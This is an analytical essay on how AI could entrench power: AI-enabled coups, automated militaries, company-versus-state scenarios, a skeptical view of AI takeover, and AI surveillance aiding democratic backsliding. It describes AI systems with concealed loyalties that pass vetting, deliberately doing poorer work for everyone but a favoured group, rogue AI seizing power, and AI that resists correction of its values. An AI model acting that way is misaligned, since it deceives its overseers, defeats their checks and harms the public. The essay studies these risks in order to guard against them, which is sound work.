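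Even if reflection tended to lead people to the same values, that would not restrain a ruler who had no wish to reflect. Rulers who did reflect might still reach different values. MacAskill thinks people's final values could depend heavily on where they started and on their early choices about changing their own minds. Finnveden is more optimistic about civilisations that sincerely try to get things right. He thinks it is hard to stay wrong for ever when many open-minded people are working on a problem with unlimited time and resources, but he is more pessimistic if they feel strongly attached to their present opinions.

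But agreement would not prove that they had succeeded. A civilisation whose AI advisers all shared the flaw in Dai's example could converge on a mistake and take the lack of dissent as confirmation. Dai hopes people will one day understand correct reasoning well enough to build AI without such flaws, but does not know how to argue that this is feasible.

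## How a small group could use AI to seize power

The argument that AI could keep a regime in place for millions of years starts with an institution that is already dominant, and doesn't cover how it became so. One way it could do so is through an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes a state, using AI in place of the human supporters it would once have needed.

Rulers have always needed soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the ministries, and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gave an example from Ghana in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (Filan 2025). Soldiers there had taken power, but people in many parts of society were so unhappy with how the country was governed, and so unwilling to cooperate, that the soldiers ended up handing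 over to a more democratic government.

Refusal is a weaker protection on the day of the coup. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some of which needed only a few battalions. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson explains that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look settled, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing that the generals support them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, each unit concludes that the others have accepted it. A tenth of an army can prevail this way even if most of the rest preferred the old government.

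In established democracies, the same logic works against plotters. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and strongly expect their colleagues to be too, so a soldier invited to join a coup would expect it to fail. Davidson thinks this makes it very hard for an American president to get active military help. That protection depends on soldiers being human, and Forethought describes three developments that could remove it. All three assume AI that is far more capable than today's and outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

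### AI that obeys one leader

An institution could replace its staff with AI systems loyal to its leader. Subordinates can now check a leader by delaying, leaking, resigning or saying no. That check would fail only if AI could do the whole job of a soldier or an official, and the institution used it in so many posts that the remaining people could no longer obstruct an order.

Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because lawmakers and the public would press for them to obey the law. But it describes how that pressure might fail. In its scenario, an army buys robots to replace its soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out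 illegal orders. Nobody has to be planning a coup when the army buys the robots. Davidson told Filan that it might be completely legal under current law to program military robots simply to follow the head of state's instructions.

The obvious remedy is to build military AI that refuses illegal orders, and to divide command so that no one person controls enough machines to take over. Refusing illegal orders is the harder part to specify, because in a constitutional crisis each side accuses the other of breaking the law, and the machines need some way to decide who is right. If they defer to a committee, the committee gains the power to stage a coup. Forethought points out that courts don't pose this risk today, because soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of the legislature and the executive. Machines trained to defer completely to the court would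 obey it. If the machines instead judge for themselves, someone may find a loophole in the text they follow, and generals may be reluctant to buy weapons that can overrule them.

### AI with a hidden loyalty

AI systems could also covertly serve one person while appearing to serve the public. This requires AI that can competently pursue a concealed aim over a long period, and institutions that have given it real power. Because vetting would fail to detect the hidden loyalty, an army might buy machines that it would reject if it knew they were loyal to a company's chief executive.

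Forethought thinks the greatest danger comes from leaders within AI companies, though officials or foreign governments could also be responsible. AI systems with hidden loyalties could fill far more posts than human spies do, because a whole AI workforce can be built from a few systems. Researchers have built experimental models that hide their goals until they can act on them. These experiments show that AI systems can conceal goals, but not that anyone could make such a system reliable enough to carry out something as complicated as a coup.

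Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties if developers gave them full access to the systems and their training records. Armed forces could also buy from several suppliers, so that if one company's machines were compromised, other companies' machines could counter them. Both safeguards weaken if one developer is far ahead. Auditors might not understand its methods, and seemingly independent suppliers might all be using its AI to design their products.

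Training military AI to do nothing during a constitutional crisis could make a coup easier, even though the rule seems cautious. Davidson told Filan that a plotter who secretly controlled 10% of the machines could then succeed, because the other 90% would stand by. These neutral machines would behave much like the hesitant soldiers in Singh's account, except that plotters would not have to mislead them. To prevent a coup, some of the machines would have to actively defend the constitution, which makes it more important that they correctly identify who is attacking it.

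### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A small group could gain a large advantage by having much better AI than everyone else. The gap in capability would have to be wide, and in a field where such a gap is decisive. An AI that could break into most military computers might be enough, for example. Unlike the dangers from loyal AI, this danger does not depend on a government or army having already handed its work to machines.

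Opponents of a power grab normally have lawyers, strategists and security experts about as good as the plotters'. Exclusive access to the best AI systems would end that balance. It would also let the plotters work without a large human staff, whose members might alert the authorities. Forethought describes several ways access could narrow. Rising costs could drive developers out of the market, a government could merge the leading projects, or AI that speeds up AI research could put one company far ahead. Executives or officials could then reserve the best systems for themselves, citing security.

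Wider access would prevent this, but giving everyone AI that can hack or design weapons would help terrorists. As a compromise, Forethought proposes sharing dangerous capabilities among several bodies that can watch one another, such as auditors, company staff and legislators from different parties, and making most other capabilities public.

The dangers also reinforce one another. A head of state with better AI advisers than anyone else could ask them how to get loyal machines into the army. AI that was secretly loyal to one person or group could give them exclusive access to its full abilities by doing poorer work for everyone else.

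### The size of the AI workforce

Forethought estimates that by 2030 a single AI project could control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers. The calculation divides the project's computing power by the amount needed to run one AI worker, then adjusts for working hours:

worker-equivalents = (total computing power ÷ computing power per copy) × 5

The estimate assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as the human brain, and that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The result spans a factor of 10,000 because that range does. The factor of 5 is included because software can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American works about 1,800. Working backwards from the result gives total computing power of about 10²³ operations a second, or roughly 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick for AI hardware. For comparison,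 about 20 million people worldwide work full-time in research and development.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's capacity at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's at around 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total. The 2030 estimate of a hundred million for one project is therefore about five times the world total those figures imply. If OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025, it would have to multiply its capacity by about 2.3 every year to reach a hundred million by the end of 2030. Doubling every year would get it to about 54 million. Epoch AI warns that continued scaling would require chip production to accelerate, which would take dramatic economic changes, since investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

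Missing the hardware target would not change the conclusion much. Putting OpenAI's 1.7 million into the same formula gives between 85,000 and 850 million worker-equivalents. Using a different method, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates that OpenAI could already deploy tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks.

The estimate depends much more on what each copy can do. A billion copies that can write software but cannot negotiate, give orders or repair a tank would not replace a state's employees. Physical work also requires robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but adds that matching people at every task would require significant technical progress. The calculation is therefore better evidence that a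 plotter might have enough planners, hackers and engineers by 2030 than that the plotter might have enough soldiers.

### Coups by automated armed forces

If armies replace soldiers with fully autonomous machines, Forethought sees three ways someone could turn those machines against the state. Their designers could make them obey a particular leader, who could then order them to seize power. The machines could be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. Or someone far better at hacking than everyone else could disable some of the machines and take control of others. Breaking into a whole army at once sounds implausible, but it would be easier if a single AI project had designed most of the machines in a hurry and reused the same software.

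The fourth way is to build a private army, which does not depend on the existing army having automated. Today that takes years and involves many people, so the authorities would notice. Forethought imagines a company whose AI has automated first its own research and then most physical work. This earns the company trillions of dollars and gives it a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive uses the factories to make small armed drones. The scenario requires AI to compress years of invention into months, and the government to let one company build all those factories without supervision.

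Every route requires some machines that can fight without people, though not a fully automated army, since coups have succeeded with small forces that kept others from intervening. But such machines barely exist. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, found in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) that American military AI mostly helps people process information. He gives the example of Maven, a system that helps to select targets. An official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that image recognition had raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war in Iran. AI has greatly changed the work of analysts, but crews still launch the weapons.

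Drones have not removed the need for people either. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of unmanned systems a year, and every one still needs at least one human pilot. AI can keep a drone on course after jamming cuts its radio link, and AI-assisted navigation has raised the share of drones that reach their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%. Ukrainian companies sell guidance modules for as little as $300. Making drones more independent is harder, partly because a small drone cannot carry much computing power. The best image-recognition models that fit on such devices perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Swarms of drones that coordinate with one another are immature and still need a pilot to control them.

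Steckler lists eight kinds of obstacles to wider use of military AI, including technical problems, resistance within the ranks, slow procurement, weak industry, testing and oversight. The Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test, and he expects changing how it fights to take longer. A total war with a rival such as China would reduce most of these obstacles, because political will would speed up reviews and win support for new tools. But the United States still would not quickly produce drones on a huge scale, because its manufacturers lack substitutes for many Chinese parts.

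This partly supports Forethought's fear that a crisis would lead armies to deploy machines without proper safeguards. War would weaken legal and procedural barriers faster than industrial ones. Steckler argues for keeping rigorous testing and human authority over the use of force, partly because soldiers will not use systems they do not trust. His evidence makes a coup by robot soldiers look unlikely in the near term. It is less informative about Forethought's scenario, in which millions of AI researchers are inventing weapons.

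### Conventional coups with AI help

AI could help plotters long before it could replace soldiers. Forethought imagines an army that still relies on people, where most officers consult the same AI adviser. A few senior officers hack the adviser and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Coup plotters have captured radio stations to spread this kind of message, but here each officer would hear it from a source they were used to trusting.

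Shared military AI systems are already spreading. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that NATO declared its own version of Maven fully operational in August 2026, after headquarters staff had used it in exercises to follow events and speed up decisions. Helping staff follow a battle is very different from persuading them to accept a new government. Officers also have telephones, colleagues and news reports, so deceiving them through a shared system would work best if the plotters could also silence or imitate those sources.

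The other conventional route is the executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the checks on their own power until no effective ones are left. Davidson told Filan that established democracies have been robust against military coups but look less robust against executive coups. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. An executive coup usually involves a long struggle with courts, legislators and opponents, and a leader with exclusive access to superior AI would have an advantage at every stage. The leader could also replace reluctant officials with obedient software, and so would no longer need an ideology broad enough to hold a large coalition together.

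In Forethought's illustration, a head of state takes charge of all advanced AI development, wins landslide elections with perfectly targeted messages, prosecutes opponents selectively, and stages a cyberattack that everyone blames on a foreign power. The leader uses the attack to justify emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature without serious resistance. Much of this depends on how persuasive AI can become, and Forethought says it is unclear how far AI will surpass people at persuasion and political strategy. If voters prove hard to sway, the leader would still have surveillance and automated administration, which can weaken democracy without a coup.

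### Whether a company could overpower a state

Some plotters might not hold public office. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Software developers already use it to find flaws before attackers do, and auditors and police may soon need it too. Eventually every army could depend on AI to defend against other armies' AI. Whoever makes the only adequate defence would then have enormous power over the people it protects.

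No company is in that position at present. Ajeya Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. She worries that a lead of a few months could matter much more if AI greatly accelerates AI research. Suppose one company is three months ahead when research speeds up tenfold. Three months later, when its rivals reach the point where the leader was when the speed-up began, the leader will have made what used to be two and a half years of progress. Its AI might by then be able to defeat every defence its rivals could build.

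Cotra sees two ways such a company could threaten a government. It could sell its AI to the police and the army, leaving the state dependent on systems that might obey the company's chief executive. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the American military. Both depend on how fast progress becomes. If research speeds up only slightly, or speeds up for every company at nearly the same time and then slows, rivals would catch up before the leader could do much with its advantage.

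Others go further and argue that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, even if it was perfectly aligned and a democracy built it. Liberal democracy relies on a balance of power in which no single person can do too much damage. If the head of a government's superintelligence programme refused to give it up, the AI would defeat any soldiers the president sent to capture the data centres, and the head of the programme could ignore any law the legislature passed. Elections and rights would then continue only for as long as that person allowed.

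On this view, there are two main ways to prevent a small group from using AI to seize power. AI could advance so gradually, and be so widely distributed, that no new generation could overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or the superintelligence itself could refuse orders that violated people's liberties. The second approach would require an AI that resists changes to its commitment to democracy, so nobody could correct a mistake in how its makers had defined democracy. The people training it would also have great power until they finished.

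The argument is valid if one person controls an AI that can beat everyone else combined, but both parts of that condition need defending. The head of a programme does not personally run its data centres, so engineers, guards and power companies could refuse to cooperate unless AI had already replaced them. The claim that the AI could defeat an army is also incomplete without an account of what it would fight with.

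### Why seizing hard power could be difficult

Steckler (2026) presses this last point in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*. The essay is about rogue AI that seizes power for itself, not human plotters, and some of its objections don't apply to both. Steckler says a rogue AI would need a wish to take over, the physical ability to defeat or deter armies, and people careless enough to let it. It would have to capture existing weapons, build its own, or convince armed forces not to fight.

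The American military has more than 2 million people and about 750 bases abroad. Most of its weapons are physically guarded, operated by people and not connected to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million of helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment. He writes that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and power grid. Armies are also slow to replace old technology. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

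These physical obstacles would also hinder human plotters, who could not hack a tank that is not connected to a network or use robot soldiers that have not been built. The military's size is less of an obstacle to them, because they only have to persuade most of the army to stay in barracks, not defeat it. A president or general starts with legal authority, personal contacts and the right to give orders. Human plotters also do not need anyone to be careless, because a head of state could use that authority to order the army to automate and to choose the suppliers. The doubt about whether AI would want power applies only to rogue AI, because human plotters have their own motive.

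Steckler also argues that takeover is unlikely because so many steps have to succeed. A plan with five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, would work about 3% of the time. But there are several possible plans, and with three independent plans of that kind, the chance that at least one works is about 9%. These numbers are only illustrative, and having alternatives could matter less than they suggest because real plans share steps. The time required is a stronger reason to doubt a takeover. Rebuilding an army around AI would take years, and Steckler expects the world to become more alert to the danger meanwhile. That alertness would help against plotters too, unless the plotter was in charge of the response.

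Competition between developers is another obstacle, especially for anyone who relies on exclusive access. If several companies have similar AI, a government threatened by one can turn to the others. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 the best systems that anyone can download were only 6–7 months behind the strongest closed models in cyber capabilities. This protection could disappear in the kind of acceleration Cotra describes. Cotra also warns that a closer race leaves less time to make AI safe. Competition offers little protection against a head of state who can command every company in the country.

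Governments can also regulate companies, raid their offices or take them over. Companies depend on others for their hardware too. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing power from firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which could in principle cut them off. A reader named Linch replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Under nationalisation, the executive branch might control the release of the most advanced AI and even the goals it pursues. This would make a company's coup less likely but give a president most of what an executive coup requires. The same is true of any safeguard that works by giving the head of state more control over developers.

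Only human plotters would face the problem of having to trust their AI. Most people would oppose the coup, so the plotters could not recruit many human experts to supervise the machines, and a misaligned AI could help them win and then keep the power for itself. Forethought accepts that a coup could succeed temporarily and end this way. The rest of the population would lose control whether the plotters or the AI kept power. Obvious signs of misalignment would probably deter a plotter, but hidden misalignment would not, and an ambitious person might accept a risk that nobody else would. This deterrent would also weaken as alignment research improved, because plotters could then rely on AI to do what they wanted. Better alignment would protect the public only if developers also used it to make AI refuse to help with a coup.

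## How AI could weaken elected government without a coup

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, the press and other checks, usually by an elected government. An executive coup is a less common, extreme form of it. Backsliding rarely comes down to a single decisive day, and the country may keep holding elections throughout. Many governments have done it without AI, but AI could make it easier by cutting the cost of watching opponents and the number of officials whose cooperation a leader needs.

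### How backsliding works

V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, measures democracy by combining the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers the quality of elections, civil liberties, and the power of courts and legislatures to restrain the executive. V-Dem also sorts countries into four types. Liberal democracies have fair elections and strong restraints on the executive, while electoral democracies have fair elections but weaker restraints. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections, but without enough freedom for them to be fair. Closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for the executive.

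Hungary went from a liberal democracy to an electoral autocracy in eight years. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Viktor Orbán's government, which took office in 2010, gradually removed checks on the executive, restricted the press and undermined the quality of elections. Hungary's score has fallen by 0.45 since 2009, the largest drop of any country whose current decline did not follow a recent period of democratisation.

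The steps do not always come in the same order, but each tends to make the next one easier. Governments often restrict freedom of expression first. Of the 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, 32 had governments that censored the media and 30 had governments that repressed civil society organisations. When few journalists can report critically, a government risks less by attacking the courts. In Slovakia, Nord and colleagues report, the government put every law enforcement body under its own command in 2024, abolished the special prosecutor's office and gained effective power over the courts and public broadcasting. Once judges and prosecutors are loyal to the government, opponents have nowhere to challenge a biased investigation or a new election rule. The leader can also give civil service posts to supporters, who decide which businesses to inspect and which complaints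 to ignore. At the next election, the opposition may still be on the ballot and officials may count the votes honestly, but opposition candidates have less money, media coverage and legal protection than the government's candidates.

Backsliding can also be fast. V-Dem's score for the United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and V-Dem no longer classes the country as a liberal democracy. Nord and colleagues note that a comparable fall took more than four years under Orbán and about a decade under India's Narendra Modi. Most of the damage was to Congress's power over the president, where the score fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, while the score for the courts' power fell from 0.90 to 0.84. In 2025 President Trump signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. The scores for elections held steady, but V-Dem reassesses those only in election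 years, so they still reflect the 2024 vote. The index relies on expert judgement, so it is more reliable for large falls like this one than for small differences between countries.

Even after long democratic backsliding, a government can still lose an election. Viktor Orbán lost Hungary's April 2026 election after 16 years in power, and *Hungary election* (Sasipornkarn and Janjevic, 2026) reports that he conceded a "painful" defeat. The opposition party Tisza won 53% of the vote to the governing coalition's 38%. According to OSW's *Elections in Hungary* (2026), an electoral system that rewards the winner turned this into a two-thirds majority, enough to change the constitution. The government's opponents had been able to protest, organise and stand for office. A government that wanted to avoid the same defeat would have to make those things harder, and AI could help it most with that.

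### What AI could add

Surveillance used to require many people, so a police force could follow a few suspects but not everyone who had been to a rally. Cameras linked to software that recognises faces or number plates can record everybody and let officers search the records. Police no longer have to decide in advance whom to watch, and people who attend a protest know that someone could identify them months later.

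Using AI to search records also makes selective enforcement easier. Rules on tax, planning and welfare are complicated enough that many people break one without noticing, and governments normally have the staff to pursue only a few offenders. If software can check everyone's records, an official can choose an opponent and then look for an offence. Each prosecution might be legally correct, so a judge who sees one case at a time would find nothing wrong. To show the bias, defendants would have to prove that government supporters had done the same things and gone unpunished, and they would need the government's data to prove it.

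Automation could also remove the protection that officials provide when they refuse, delay or leak improper orders. Robot soldiers raise the same concern, but a leader can tilt an election through clerical work alone, such as striking opposition voters off the register or auditing every newspaper that criticizes the government. AI is far closer to doing this work than to replacing an army.

Automated decisions can also be hard to contest. To appeal a decision, people have to know that it was made, on what grounds, and who is responsible for it. If a program marks a benefit claim as suspicious, the clerk may be unable to explain why, the supplier may treat its methods as a trade secret, and the ministry may say that the clerk had the final word. The claimant could still appeal, but a court would have little to examine.

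### Six AI systems under different kinds of government

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, looked for these problems in six real systems, three of them in established Western democracies. They used public records, audits, leaked material, press investigations and interviews, mostly examined in July and August 2025. The table uses their regime types, which predate the downgrading of the United States.

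| System | Country and regime type | Purpose | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States, liberal democracy | Private number-plate cameras that police can search | Vague reasons for searches and nobody clearly responsible |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, electoral democracy | Finding suspects in public places | Wide police discretion and no dedicated regulation |
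| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands, liberal democracy | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | More false alarms about non-Dutch applicants |
| Lavender | Israel, electoral democracy | Identifying suspected militants in Gaza | Loose criteria and very brief human checks |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China, closed autocracy | Combining police and other data in Xinjiang | Mass detention of Uyghurs on arbitrary grounds |
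| Sfera | Russia, electoral autocracy | Paying by face on the Moscow metro | Arrests of protesters |

Sania, Ziosi and Barez followed each system through ten stages: the original idea, public justification, procurement, design, connection to other systems, testing, launch, outside oversight, built-in safeguards, and current state. At each stage they looked for features that could support six characteristics of authoritarian rule. These are an executive that monopolises force and other means of compulsion; weakened oversight; symbolic safeguards, which exist on paper but which nobody properly enforces; control of information, including surveillance; repression of people before they have done anything; and official categories that exclude some groups from political life or basic rights.

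A technology adopted for convenience can become a political tool. Moscow's authorities introduced Sfera, a facial recognition system, to modernise payment on the metro. By 2022, police had used it to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many previous protesters also said that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, before any protest had taken place. Russia's 2022 law restricts how organisations handle biometric data but exempts law enforcement and the security services.

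Lavender, a system that proposed targets for the Israeli military, illustrates how human approval of each decision can be a symbolic safeguard when reviewers have no time to exercise judgement. The military said that analysts checked whether each proposed target met the criteria in international law and its own rules. But investigative reporters found that analysts under pressure to meet performance standards spent only about 20 seconds confirming that a target was male, although the system had an error rate of about 10%.

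Sania and colleagues found that the same features enabled authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected the features to differ greatly. Officials relied too heavily on automated results. Agencies pooled large amounts of data, and police or soldiers took over systems meant for ordinary administration. The law had gaps, users ignored the rules, and protected groups suffered particular harm.

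The systems did not have to be advanced either. In Xinjiang, sophisticated cameras collected the data, but simple rules determined who was detained, and the warning signs included a person's emotions and facial expressions. Inaccurate software can still be useful for repression, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city of a million organise protests, and that a program flags 99% of them but also 1% of everyone else. It will flag 990 organisers and 9,990 other people, so about 91% of its suspects will have organised nothing. A court that required evidence against each person would throw out most of the cases, but a government that only wanted to prevent protests could detain or threaten everyone on the list. The mistakes might even help the government by frightening people who were thinking of joining in.

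Six cases cannot show how common these features are or how much difference each one makes. Sania and colleagues needed systems with public documentation in English, so they may have missed the most secret ones. They also looked only for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that might counteract them to later research, so they were likely to find something troubling in every country. Finding weak oversight in both a welfare check in Amsterdam and a targeting system in Gaza does not make the two equally dangerous, because they differ so much in purpose and severity.

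The evidence therefore supports the claim that the features appear under every type of regime, but not the claim that regime type makes little difference to what happens next. Moscow's police used their system against protesters. Amsterdam's officials tested SlimmeCheck, found that it was biased and did worse than the existing procedure, and shut it down. SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six systems that a government has formally dismantled. Lavender is reportedly no longer in use, and the other four are expanding.

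### Number-plate cameras in the United States

Of these cases, Flock Safety least resembles the usual picture of an authoritarian government, because no government runs it. The company's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities. Customers such as businesses and homeowners' associations own the data their cameras collect and can share it with the police. Police can also connect the system to state and national databases. Some of these databases are often out of date, which raises the risk that police will stop the wrong person.

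Some states limit by law what agencies may do with number-plate data, but Sania and colleagues describe how federal agencies can get round those laws through informal sharing. Their sources include reports by the news site 404 Media about emails showing casual cooperation between local police and ICE, the federal immigration agency, and about a Texas officer who searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. Police must record a reason for every search, but investigators found that the reasons were often too vague for an audit to detect misuse. Flock itself cannot detect abuse by its users.

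One leader can easily direct a central surveillance system, but a court or a new government then has only one thing to shut down. Flock's camera network has no such centre, so when a town ends its contract, it removes only its own cameras, and officers elsewhere can keep searching the rest. The company, its customers and the police can each say that someone else is responsible. A backsliding government would find such a network convenient because the cameras would already be in place and it would not have to ask a legislature to pay for them.

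Towns buy number-plate cameras because they help police solve ordinary crimes, and the evidence above does not show that the cameras have helped any American politician stay in office. The risk is that a less scrupulous government could abuse a network that its predecessors allowed to grow without effective controls.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many protests facial-recognition AI prevented in China, which case studies of police using such systems against protesters cannot show. It compared 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government purchases of the technology between 2013 and 2019. The reports covered protests, public demands and threats such as calls for a boycott. The study followed each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, from quarter to quarter.

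Unrest led police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity usually varies, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because police buy most where they expect trouble, it is difficult to measure whether the technology works. A simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests.

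Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get round this problem. Thunder or heavy rain can change how many people take to the streets on a day when unrest is breaking out elsewhere, and the police cannot choose the weather. An algorithm picked out the combinations of local weather and unrest elsewhere that best predicted unrest in each prefecture. Beraja and colleagues then tested whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect where police had already bought more AI. Their basic estimate was:

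effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × police AI

Where police had bought an average amount of AI in the past, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. When the stock of past purchases was one standard deviation above average, the same change in weather raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was at least half where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no clear effect, which suggests that the ability to identify people mattered more than the sight of a camera.

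The evidence for the one-quarter figure is only moderately strong. It passes the usual 5% test of statistical significance in two of the four main versions of the analysis and only a looser 10% test in the other two. The result for AI and cameras together passes the 5% test in all four. AI was also not distributed randomly across prefectures, so some other feature of the places that bought a lot of it might explain the difference. Beraja and colleagues checked the most likely alternatives. They found that AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect on unrest, so the result does not seem to come from having a modern or well-run local government. Past unrest did not explain the difference either.

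Censorship could also bias the results, because the data come from news reports. If the police forces that bought the most AI were also the best at keeping protests out of the news, the technology would look more effective than it was. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have not generally targeted reports of local unrest, and that the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest.

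After police forces bought AI, they hired fewer officers the following year, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This somewhat supports the idea that AI lets a government control people with fewer human helpers. Nobody measured whether the remaining officers became less able to refuse orders.

Repression also helped the industry. Two years after a company won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it had produced about 49% more software than it otherwise would have, including software for commercial customers. Such companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Governments elsewhere could therefore buy tools that Chinese police had helped pay to develop.

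The estimates cover an older generation of AI in a country that was already a closed autocracy. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and fewer local protests alone would not keep a national government in power. A democratic government with the same software would also need laws and judges that allowed it to detain protesters. Backsliding often removes these legal and judicial obstacles, so surveillance technology could become more dangerous even if it stays the same.

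### How much of the democratic decline involves AI

Nord and colleagues counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, though the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95 because some countries are close to the dividing line. About 74% of the world's people live in autocracies and 7% in liberal democracies. The 44 countries that are becoming less democratic contain 41% of the world's population, while the 18 becoming more democratic contain 5%. Using the same classification, Our World in Data calculates that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India's 1.4 billion people account for most of that fall, so the decline looks less severe when measured by the number of countries.

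Much of the decline in democracy began too early for capable AI to have caused it. The world's average democracy score, weighted by population, peaked in 2003 and has since fallen by 30%. With every country counted equally, the average peaked in 2012 and has fallen by 10%. The declines in Hungary, Serbia and India all started around 2009. The number of countries becoming less democratic reached a record of 50 in 2021, before chatbots such as ChatGPT were available. It has since fallen slightly, but some countries left the list only after becoming stable autocracies.

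Governments also used mostly old methods, such as pressuring broadcasters, relying on friendly judges and giving posts to loyalists. American democracy declined sharply in 2025, after AI had become far more capable, but Nord and colleagues attribute the decline to the president concentrating power and Congress letting him, neither of which required AI.

The clearest evidence that AI has helped political repression comes from Moscow and Chinese cities, in countries that were already autocracies. In the democracies that Sania and colleagues studied, there is evidence of errors, discrimination and poor oversight, but none that AI made it impossible for the government to lose an election. In the documented cases, AI has so far done more to strengthen existing autocracies than to turn democracies into new ones.

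This pattern suggests that AI could matter most in the later stages of backsliding. A leader can weaken courts and the press with ordinary political methods, but then has to stop the opposition from recovering. In Hungary, protests against Orbán's government grew in the years before it lost the 2026 election, and the opposition organised for the vote. If Hungarian police had arrested likely protesters before each public holiday, as police did in Moscow, that movement might have been smaller, though nobody can say whether it would still have won. The Chinese study measured how far police AI weakened the link between favourable weather and unrest, which is not enough to predict how such technology would affect an election.

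### Whether AI could strengthen oversight

Democratic governments could use AI too, and some of the same abilities would help the people who hold those governments to account. An auditor could check every public contract instead of a sample. Journalists could search thousands of pages of official documents in an afternoon, and citizens could get help with forms and appeals that they now find too difficult. Better public services might also reduce support for leaders who promise to get rid of slow institutions.

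*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook of such ideas by 59 authors. It describes an assistant, developed by Karacapilidis and colleagues, that would check facts, summarise public feedback and point out contradictions in a debate. Sharoff proposes using AI to put official language into plain words and to help people turn everyday experience into arguments that institutions will recognise. The handbook also reports encouraging results from the Swiss city of Aarau, where fairer ways of counting votes produced more winners and represented more voters, but these benefits came mainly from the voting method and would not require much AI. Most of the proposals describe what AI could do for democracy, so they are weaker evidence than a measured effect on protest.

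Automated systems can also keep better records than people do. An officer who follows someone for private reasons may leave no trace, whereas Flock's camera system logs every search. The logs were too vague for proper audits, but investigators could discover that only because the logs existed. If the law required a specific reason and a case number for each search, and let an independent body read the entries, an automated system might be easier to supervise than the officers it replaced.

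SlimmeCheck is the best evidence that this kind of oversight can work. Amsterdam let outsiders evaluate the system, disclosed the pilot results and compared the system with the procedure it was meant to replace. Those results gave officials a publicly defensible reason to stop the project. But Amsterdam's government was willing to find out that it had made a mistake, and a government trying to escape scrutiny can withhold the data, dismiss the auditors or ignore their findings.

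Better tools may not be enough to make legislatures investigate the executive more actively. V-Dem's experts rate how actively they do so on a scale from 0 to 4, and the rating for the US Congress fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025. Over the same period, the AI tools available to members of Congress became much better at reading documents and finding irregularities.

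## How AI could make inequality larger and lasting

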